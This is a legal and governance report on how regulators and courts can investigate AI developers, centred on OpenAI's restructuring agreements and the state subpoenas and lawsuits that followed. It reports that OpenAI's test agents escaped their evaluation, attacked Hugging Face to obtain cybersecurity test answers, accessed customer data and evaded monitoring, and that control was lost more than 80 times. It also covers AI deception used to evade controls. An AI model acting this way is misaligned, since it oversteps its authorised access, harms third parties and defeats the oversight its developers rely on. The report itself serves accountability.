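| Demand documents and sworn testimony | Government Code § 12588 | Title 29, §§ 2504 and 2508 |
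| Review major transactions | Corporations Code §§ 5913 (sales of assets) and 6010 (mergers) | No general notice rule |
| Sue to enforce a charity's purpose | Government Code § 12591; Corporations Code § 5250 | Common-law powers, preserved by Title 29, § 2504 |
| Ask a court to remove directors | Corporations Code § 5223 | No equivalent charity statute |

The most useful provision for an investigator is California's Government Code section 12588, which lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its founding documents. The attorney general can order any person to appear in the county where that person lives or is found, give information under oath and produce papers. Unlike a shareholder in Delaware, the attorney general does not have to show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and the demand is not limited to a list of formal board records.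 An engineer at OpenAI's for-profit company could therefore have to testify if the evidence would help show whether the nonprofit was following its purpose.

A California investigation usually begins less forcefully. A presentation by the California Attorney General's Office lists the steps it can take:

1. an informal contact or a letter asking for records;
2. a subpoena;
3. a letter telling the charity what to correct;
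4. a formal assurance that the charity will comply;
5. administrative action, such as suspending its registration;
6. a civil suit;
7. criminal charges.

Cases often start with complaints from the public or something odd in a charity's annual filings. Nonprofit Law Blog notes that investigations are confidential, so a person who complains may never find out how far the investigation went.

If the attorney general sues, the court can order a charity's directors to correct a departure from its purpose, which might mean returning diverted assets. When a court removes a director at the attorney general's request, California's *Corporations Code section 5223* also lets it bar that person from re-election for a time. Under California's *Government Code section 12598*, the defendants pay the state's reasonable legal and expert costs, but if the court finds the suit frivolous, it can make the state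 pay the charity's costs instead. Under *section 12591* of the same code, no court can change or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case, so a donor and a charity can't settle a dispute by rewriting the charity's purpose on their own.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but California supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. The sections of the state's Corporations Code on examining nonprofits and removing their directors were written for corporations formed in California, so OpenAI could argue that they don't apply to it. However, the judge in Musk's case applied section 5142 of the same code.

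The Delaware Code's *State Department of Justice* chapter lets the state's attorney general subpoena witnesses and evidence in matters of "public peace, safety and justice" and question people under oath. But Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no requirement for a charity to notify the attorney general before it sells its assets. The state's special rules on conversions cover only nonprofit healthcare. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore began her review of OpenAI after reading news reports.

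### The first restructuring plan

Jennings opened the review on October 9, 2024. In a letter to OpenAI's lawyers, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*, she asked to examine any deal before it closed, to make sure that charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration". OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, answered that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake.

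California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said his own investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would mean it began in the spring of 2024. On December 6 a deputy, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI citing the clause in its founding documents that irrevocably dedicated its assets to its charitable purpose. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that the letter asked how OpenAI planned to restructure, what its assets were worth and how it would transfer them. The letter gave the company until January 8 to reply. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had met the deadline, the office declined to comment on a continuing investigation.

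Under the plan OpenAI announced in late December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate philanthropy with its own staff, funding projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own a minority of the company's shares but no longer control the company. An attorney general supervising the nonprofit could then have asked how it used its money, but would have had little authority over how the company developed AI.

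Opponents of OpenAI's conversion had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two independent foundations. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen wanted a similar arrangement for OpenAI, and estimated that control of the company was by itself worth at least $30 billion. Meta, a competitor, also urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta to stop the conversion.

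In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its plans. By then OpenAI had changed those plans, announcing on May 5 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta.

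### From the revised plan to the October decisions

Reviewing the new plan took almost another six months. Jennings hired independent lawyers and an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse it, and coordinated with Bonta's office. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board. In the letter, quoted by Obsolete, they called the deaths "unacceptable" and argued that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. They had extended their inquiry, under the same authority, from the value of assets to the safety of a product.

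Bonta signed the memorandum on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and compared the outcome with the first plan:

| | First plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | No special role for the nonprofit | The nonprofit appoints them |
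| Safety and security decisions | Directors balance the mission against profit | Directors consider only the mission |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the company | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant |

Other conditions received less attention. The nonprofit gets free access to the company's research and staff, and if the two disagree about how much it reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Any change to the company's stated mission or sale of its material assets as a whole needs the nonprofit's approval.

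The states had leverage because OpenAI needed to convert quickly. Axios reported that investors could ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. Jennings and Bonta could therefore win concessions by withholding their agreement, without proving anything in court. OpenAI also had leverage. According to Obsolete, its executives had privately suggested that the company might leave California, though Altman said he had told Bonta it would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

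Obsolete argued that the law should have allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI showed that the new structure would advance the mission better than the old one. It also argued that the two attorneys general, both elected, had made a political choice. A lawsuit would have tested the legal argument, but it would have been slow and uncertain, and defeat might have left the nonprofit without the control it kept.

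The public learned very little from the review about how OpenAI had governed itself, because neither state published a factual report or its advisers' findings. California's agreement relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, but Not For Private Gain could not assess that claim because the profit caps were still secret. Microsoft's caps became public the following year through Musk's lawsuit.

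### The memorandum as a continuing investigation

Under the memorandum, Bonta's office doesn't need a new complaint or subpoena to ask OpenAI questions. The document gives it several regular sources of information:

| Term | What the state receives |
|---|---|
| Meetings with the nonprofit | Members of its Mission & Strategy Committee are available twice a year |
| Meetings with the company | Senior managers are available every quarter, or more often if needed |
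| Advance notice | At least 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to certain changes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Warning of material changes to its authority, and a copy of the contract that gives it approval rights |
| Expert help | Reimbursement of reasonable costs when the state reviews a change that requires 21 days' notice |

Before each meeting, OpenAI must help set an agenda and supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. A state lawyer who hears about a skipped safety test could put it on the agenda for the next quarterly meeting, then ask the nonprofit's directors whether managers had told them the same thing. Conflicting answers would be a good reason to demand documents. But the answers are not automatically under oath, so the lawyer would still need section 12588 to get sworn testimony.

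The 21-day notice covers a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. Suppose OpenAI agreed to merge with a larger company that would take control. The nonprofit would have to send the attorney general all the material facts before consenting. If it left any out, the notice would not count as filed and the 21 days would not begin. The state could hire bankers or AI specialists to study the merger, bill the nonprofit for their work, and ask a court to intervene before the deal closed.

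That list does not include releasing a model, and it includes closing a safety team or weakening a testing policy only if the change alters the committee's authority. The state therefore gets its earliest warning about changes to the company's structure and may learn of a dangerous launch only after it happens.

The clauses on reliance could matter in a dispute because Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out no material facts. If documents later showed that OpenAI had misdescribed how its safety committee worked, the attorney general could argue that the condition had failed and that he was free to challenge the restructuring. A court would be reluctant to unwind a company whose shares had since changed hands, but the threat might be enough to obtain a correction. The memorandum also reserves all the attorney general's other rights,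 so he can still investigate.

### What the memorandum lacks

The memorandum sets no fixed penalties for breaches and no deadlines for correcting them. If OpenAI misses a quarterly meeting or publishes a vague report, the attorney general would have to go to the San Francisco court named in the agreement and persuade a judge to order a remedy. OpenAI's lawyers will know that this is a lot of effort for a small breach.

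It also does not require anyone to publish what the state learns. The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, but it writes that report itself. The 21-day notices are a partial exception because they must follow a state regulation under which the California Attorney General's Office keeps charities' notices and its own responses in public files. A proposed change of control could therefore leave a public record, unlike a quarterly conversation about safety.

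The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., so it does not formally bind the company, though many of its promises concern what the company will do. If the company's managers refused to cooperate, the state would first complain to the nonprofit, whose directors would then have to use their control over the company. Most of those directors also sit on the company's board.

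Not For Private Gain wanted the attorneys general to require the Safety and Security Committee to document each important decision at the time, showing that it had considered only the mission. The memorandum doesn't require this, so an official who suspected that the committee had approved a launch for commercial reasons might find no written record of its reasons. The committee's powers also depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution that was not public when the group wrote its statement.

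### The first year

Board membership is the easiest term for outsiders to check. Within a year of the restructuring, OpenAI had to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, in addition to Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. In July 2026 it appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board alone.

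That gave the nonprofit two separate directors out of 11. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the agreement's first anniversary, accepted that Christiano's appointment met the minimum. But it called the timing closer to public relations than good governance, because the appointment came during the controversy over the Hugging Face attack.

Christiano's appointment satisfied Delaware's condition, but whether it met California's is less clear than the review assumed. California's memorandum promises that "at least one current NFP director", in addition to Kolter, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" means in office at the deadline, but not if it means already a director in October 2025. In the second case, one of the overlapping directors should have left the company's board. Bonta would probably gain little by litigating the difference,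 since a new director with safety expertise is arguably better than an existing one with a lighter workload.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee therefore has a member who has publicly stated doubts about the company it oversees, but his appointment does not give him a majority.

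It is harder to judge whether some of OpenAI's other conduct breached the memorandum. The *OpenAI Report Card* criticised OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement and for dissolving four safety teams over about two years. The memorandum defines the mission by the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere would not necessarily be a breach, and it does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team. The *Report Card* also listed business deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal stake, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Altman, Greg Brockman and a director, Adam D'Angelo, all held Cerebras equity. Such a deal is not automatically a breach, but the memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and the attorney general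 could ask for records showing who approved the contract and who recused themselves.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the private meetings took place or what came of them. Bonta served a subpoena when he investigated the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit he filed in November 2026 names the nonprofit as a defendant but is based on unfair-competition and nuisance law rather than the charity statutes.

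### Whether overlapping boards make control nominal

The nonprofit controls the company by appointing its directors, but critics objected that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors would be appointing themselves. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the safety committee needed more independence from anyone motivated by profit.

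Not For Private Gain made the argument in more detail. If the directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint its board does almost nothing for the mission and may mostly protect them from the company's other large shareholders. Those shareholders can remove members of that board by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and could use this power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. The group also worried that the warrant, which rewards a steep rise in the share price, gives even the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed.

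Defenders of the arrangement can point out that directors who sit on both boards owe a legal duty to the mission when they act for the nonprofit. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that this gives the attorneys general an ongoing way to enforce that duty. They could object if the nonprofit kept a company director who undermined the mission, or if its committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would have had no grounds to do so under the first plan. Directors on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties, though the company's compliance chief helps provide it.

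Not For Private Gain conceded that supervision might become more active, because the attorneys general now have meetings to attend and specific terms to check. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role" but thought much would depend on who its members were and how they related to OpenAI.

Because directors sit on both boards, the nonprofit's board is an unreliable check on the company, and the nonprofit's control depends on whether the attorneys general are willing to enforce the directors' duties. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But in a charity-law case against these directors, the state would have to prove why they made a decision, and it would have to get the evidence from the directors themselves.

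An attorney general also has to work out which complaints serve the public. Meta and Musk both wanted the states to stop a competitor. In April 2026, OpenAI in turn asked California and Delaware to examine Musk's conduct in trying to block its restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

### The Charity Commission for England and Wales

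England and Wales have a specialised regulator, the Charity Commission, which can do more without a court and usually tells the public more afterwards. When it receives a complaint, it first assesses whether the matter falls within its role. If so, it may open a compliance case, in which staff question and advise the trustees and may set out what they need to change. For more serious concerns, it can open a statutory inquiry under section 46 of the Charities Act 2011, even if it hasn't opened a compliance case first.

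During an inquiry, the Commission can order people to supply documents and written answers or to give evidence, including under oath. If it finds misconduct or mismanagement, or a need to protect the charity's property, it can suspend trustees, freeze transactions and appoint an interim manager to run all or part of the charity. In some cases it can also remove trustees permanently, and they can then appeal to a tribunal. California's attorney general, by contrast, has to ask a judge to remove a director.

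The Commission normally publishes a report of its findings and the action it took when a statutory inquiry ends. It publishes reports on compliance cases more selectively. A report that names an organisation's failures is more useful to an investigator than a list of promises about the future, such as the one the OpenAI review produced.

Such a case can begin with a complaint from staff. In August 2025, some staff at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, complained to the Commission. The institute is a research charity, not a commercial AI developer. The staff accused its leadership of misusing public funds, presiding over a toxic culture and failing to deliver the charity's mission. They also feared the institute might collapse because the government had threatened to withdraw its funding. The Commission said it was assessing the concerns to determine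 whether it had a regulatory role, and had not yet decided whether to open an inquiry.

The staff could complain to the Commission without owning shares, having donated or getting permission to sue. But the Commission does not have to investigate a complaint, and it looks at how trustees run a charity, such as whether they controlled spending and dealt with warnings properly. It would not normally decide whether a research programme was scientifically sound or an AI model was safe.

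The Commission has no authority over an ordinary company that builds AI. If a British charity controlled such a company, in the way that OpenAI's nonprofit controls its business, the Commission could investigate the trustees' oversight and order the company to hand over relevant documents. It could suspend the charity's trustees, but not someone who sat only on the company's board.

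## State subpoenas and lawsuits after the attack on Hugging Face

An attorney general can also investigate an AI developer under general business laws, which apply whether or not a charity controls the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Alabama, California and Delaware then subpoenaed OpenAI, and California and several private groups sued it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
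| August 20 | Alabama issues a subpoena |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a report on the attack |
| September | California announces a formal investigation |
| September 29 | A legal nonprofit sues OpenAI |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena |
| November 2 | The press reports a subpoena from Delaware |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits sue OpenAI and four other developers |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

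### What OpenAI had promised and what it knew

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

Two of OpenAI's safety commitments are in dispute. The company assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments and monitored them robustly. Its Preparedness Framework also called for continuous monitoring, which California alleges OpenAI failed to implement, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

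OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. But staff had noticed the agents' message board in May, and on June 27 responders had advised against stopping the evaluation. OpenAI's account could still be true, because people can notice odd activity without realising that agents have escaped. An investigator would want to know whether the monitoring system raised no alarm or raised one that nobody acted on. If there was no alarm, whoever approved the system may be responsible. If there was one, the investigator would have to find out who received it and whether they had the authority to stop the evaluation.

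It also matters whether OpenAI had promised that a person would watch the tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, the evaluator that examined the attack, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

### How an investigative subpoena works

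State laws, often consumer-protection laws, let attorneys general issue investigative subpoenas before filing a lawsuit. Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code give this power to the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, for any subject their department oversees. California's attorney general therefore does not need to rely on the separate power to investigate charities.

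The state can issue a subpoena without showing that anyone broke the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that an agency may investigate just to make sure a company is obeying the law. But the agency must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The California Supreme Court applied a similar test to state subpoenas in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).

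A company can resist a subpoena by objecting that a request is too broad, negotiating a shorter list or a later deadline, or withholding documents that attorney-client privilege protects. It can also ask a court to cancel or narrow the subpoena, or hand over very little and wait to see what the state does.

If the state wants to force the issue in California, it has to go through these steps:

1. The attorney general asks a superior court to enforce the subpoena.
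2. The judge orders the company to explain why it has not complied.
3. If the subpoena is valid, the judge orders the company to comply.
4. If the company disobeys that order, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose penalties.

A company that stalls therefore risks little until a judge rules against it, though it may provoke a lawsuit.

The public may never see what a state obtains by subpoena. California makes it a crime for officials to reveal confidential business information they obtained this way, except in a report to the head of their department or in legal proceedings.

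### What Alabama asked for

Alabama published its subpoena, which gives an unusually clear view of what a state wants to know. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* uses the state's law against deceptive trade practices. It makes 16 requests and gave OpenAI 25 days to answer them. The most useful for a governance investigation are these:

| Request | What the answer could establish |
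|---|---|
| Everyone involved in the attack or the testing that led to it | Whom to question |
| All materials about how OpenAI discovered the attack | Who knew, and when |
| The safety measures in place during the testing | Whether OpenAI kept its commitments |
| Everyone who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing | Whether managers had received warnings |
| Documents about those concerns | What managers did about the warnings |
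| Policies and oversight for evaluations, and concerns that they were lacking | Whether the company's procedures were adequate |
| Documents about other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's models | Whether the attack was part of a pattern |

The subpoena does not specifically request board minutes or papers from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). A separate request for all documents about the attack or the testing would cover any of these that discuss either subject. But if the committee never heard about the testing, the state might receive no committee papers and have to ask why.

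The request for the names of staff who raised concerns could harm those staff. Investigators need to talk to them, but some may have complained in confidence, and OpenAI would have to compile the list itself. An attorney general could reduce this risk by letting employees contact the state directly.

OpenAI must also preserve relevant documents, even those it considers privileged. For each document it withholds or redacts, it must give the author, recipients, date and subject, and explain the privilege it claims. If a document was destroyed, OpenAI must identify who did it and explain why. An employee must swear that the company searched diligently and that its answers are complete. These rules make it harder to conceal gaps, because an investigator can question the person who signed.

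OpenAI could object that the subpoena is too broad. It defines "relating to" as relevant "in any way", and one request covers every document relating to the attack. OpenAI could also argue that testing in a research environment has little to do with deceiving consumers in Alabama. The state could reply that it needs the test records to check whether what OpenAI told those consumers about safety was true. If OpenAI refused to comply, it might also dispute an Alabama court's authority over a company in San Francisco.

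### California's investigation

When the attack happened, OpenAI was already facing subpoenas that several states had issued in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Associated Press, 2026). In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Later that month he subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models and the risks they posed, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also noted press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

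Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint mentions unauthorised access to a foreign government's health databases and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

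The difference between 80 and 27 does not by itself prove deception. Some of the incidents may have been minor or discovered only recently, and OpenAI may not have had a duty to publish every one. To show that the company misled people, the state would need to compare the undisclosed incidents with what OpenAI was telling the public when it learned of them. That would require a dated list of incidents, naming who reviewed each one.

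California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide that detail. Attorney General Bonta says the company replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which contained only general accounts of selected incidents. If so, his office received few, if any, of the internal messages that would show who decided to continue the testing.

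OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said that the company took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with the state. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which gives this some support. But acknowledging a total does not explain the incidents, and other developers' failures would not excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI.

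No court has yet decided whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation, misled the public or ignored warnings. The complaint makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning the state thinks they are true but has not proved them.

### Why California used consumer and nuisance law

The complaint's title page cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint names OpenAI's nonprofit as a defendant, but neither law concerns charities, and the introduction does not mention the nonprofit's charitable purpose or its memorandum with the state.

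| Route | What the state would have to prove | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or misleading business conduct | Orders to stop, penalties, restitution |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with public rights | An order to remove the danger |
| Charity law | A departure from the nonprofit's purpose or a breach of its directors' duties | Correction, return of assets, removal of directors |
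| The memorandum | A breach of its terms | An order to comply |
| SB 53 | A breach of the AI safety statute, such as failing to follow the company's published framework | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

Unfair competition is easier to prove than a breach of directors' duties. California only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that anyone intended to deceive. This helps a state that has received few internal documents, but California could then win without establishing who ignored a warning. That question could still come up when the court sets a penalty, because judges must consider how wilful the misconduct was.

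The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the maximum at $2,500 per violation would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. By that count, if OpenAI misled a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

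The nuisance claim concerns future danger as well as past harm. California argues that another loss of control could endanger almost anything connected to the internet. OpenAI can cite the changes it announced in August, including more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. The court may then have to decide whether those changes work, which would require evidence about current testing as well as the events of July.

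Filing suit also gives the state access to discovery. In California's courts, a defendant's first challenge to a complaint does not automatically pause discovery, so Bonta may get documents sooner than a shareholder bringing a derivative suit in Delaware. Because the nonprofit is a defendant, the state can demand the SSC's minutes, which shareholders of OpenAI Group have no right to inspect. If those minutes showed that directors had put revenue ahead of safety, Bonta could ask to add a charity claim.

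### Delaware's subpoena

In *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware's Department of Justice had subpoenaed OpenAI, about a year after approving the company's restructuring. Attorney General Kathy Jennings may be looking into public safety, the nonprofit's oversight of the company, or both.

A public safety inquiry would cover how the agents escaped and whether they could escape again. An inquiry into the nonprofit would cover what its directors knew about the testing and whether they used their power to stop it. Jennings could also compare OpenAI's answers with what its executives had told her office in the quarterly meetings she negotiated in 2025. A discrepancy might give her grounds to question the directors under oath.

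### AI safety statutes as a source of evidence

A subpoena can only produce records that exist. New state laws on AI safety require developers to create some of those records in advance.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. If a company changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator can therefore establish what the company had promised on a particular day and then subpoena the redacted parts.

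The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The date of discovery therefore has legal consequences, and a developer has a reason to record it carefully. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

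- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their theft or alteration, if someone is hurt or killed;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

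Nobody appears to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the last category is the most likely to apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke out without deceiving anyone, or that the test had invited such behaviour. The state could reply that a test of hacking skills does not invite a model to evade the company's monitoring. If OpenAI is right, it could have lost control of agents more than 80 times without having to file any incident reports. Outsiders can't easily check whether it filed any, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

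SB 53's whistleblower provisions may produce better evidence of what directors knew. A large developer must give employees who work on catastrophic risk a way to report dangers anonymously. It must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and it must pass reports and responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an engineer reported through this channel that agents were escaping, the directors should have received the warning and would find it hard to claim months later that nobody had told them. But employees may not use the channel if they don't trust it.

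New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A report written that quickly may contain mistakes, but it can still be valuable because the company has had little time to prepare a defence and investigators can compare it with later versions.

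Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described it as the first state law to require annual audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Before anything went wrong, an auditor could find that a company had stopped monitoring its tests. That would give directors a written warning and a later investigator a record of who received it. An auditor who only checked that the company had a monitoring policy would probably miss the problem.

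### Private suits under the Unfair Competition Law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first suit over the attack. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explained. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

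Losing that defence does not necessarily make OpenAI liable, because LASST must still prove that it acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The messages from May and June could be crucial. LASST's claim becomes much stronger if they show that staff understood the agents had escaped and let them continue, but OpenAI has a good answer if staff merely failed to understand what they saw.

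On November 12, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and LASST's Tyler Whitmer, who had also opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies only on that law and seeks a court order, not money.

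The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. They cite incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly".

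These warnings are good evidence that the companies' leaders recognised the danger, but they do not show that anyone broke a promise, or who did. Leaders can also argue that warning people about a risk is the opposite of misleading them. The nonprofits would have a stronger case if they could show that a company had publicly promised a particular safeguard and then ran tests without it.

Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs also have to establish standing. Since 2004, they have had to show that the unfair practice caused them to lose money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A nonprofit that had to help organisations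 affected by the attacks secure their systems, for example, would have a better claim than one that had only campaigned for stricter laws.

If the nonprofits establish standing and their case survives the companies' first challenges, they could demand documents from all five developers. A judge might limit those demands because the complaint covers so much. But even limited discovery could reveal whether other companies also continued testing after seeing warnings, which would help a court assess OpenAI's claim that California singled it out.

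## Asking a court to order an inquiry

In some countries, a court can order independent investigators to examine a company before anyone has proved wrongdoing. This is more neutral than a lawsuit, where the people investigating are trying to win, or an internal review commissioned by directors whom the findings may affect. The Dutch procedure is especially powerful because the court can also suspend directors and remove a shareholder's voting rights during the investigation. The court did both at the chipmaker Nexperia in October 2025. Such procedures mostly do not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers incorporated in the United States.

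### Who can start a Dutch inquiry

The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, is the only Dutch court that can order an inquiry into an organisation's policy and affairs. Law & More's *Enterprise Chamber (Ondernemingskamer)*, a guide by a Dutch law firm, explains who can petition for one under Articles 2:345 to 2:347 of the Dutch Civil Code:

| Petitioner | Condition |
|---|---|
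| Shareholders of a company with issued capital of up to €22.5 million | 10% of the capital, or shares with a nominal value of €225,000 |
| Shareholders of a company with more capital | 1% of the capital |
| Shareholders of a listed company | 1% of the capital, or shares worth €20 million |
| The company itself | Acts through its management board or supervisory board |
| A trade union | Has members working in the business and has had full legal capacity for two years |
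| The advocate general at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Acts in the public interest |
| A trustee in bankruptcy | None |
| Anyone else | The company's articles or an agreement with the company must grant the right |

Issued capital means the nominal value of the shares, which can be far below their market price. An AI start-up worth billions could therefore fall into the first category, and its shareholders would normally need 10% to request an inquiry. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI, is listed in New York, so holding €20 million of its shares should be enough.

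A Dutch AI developer could sign an agreement letting an outside safety organisation petition for an inquiry, even if that organisation owned no shares. The advocate general could also petition if nobody with a financial stake wanted to. Delaware has no close equivalent of either power.

The procedure also covers foundations and associations that run a business large enough to need a works council, which represents staff, according to AMS Advocaten's *Access to the inquiry procedure*. In an association, 300 members or a tenth of the membership can petition, under the text in Staatsblad (2012), the official gazette. A foundation has no members, so if one ran an AI laboratory, the petition would probably have to come from its own board, a trade union or the advocate general.

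### From the letter of objection to the final ruling

Before petitioning, a shareholder must send written objections to the company's management board and any supervisory board, and give them reasonable time to investigate and act (Article 2:349). A trade union must ask the works council for its opinion. The company itself can petition without sending written objections.

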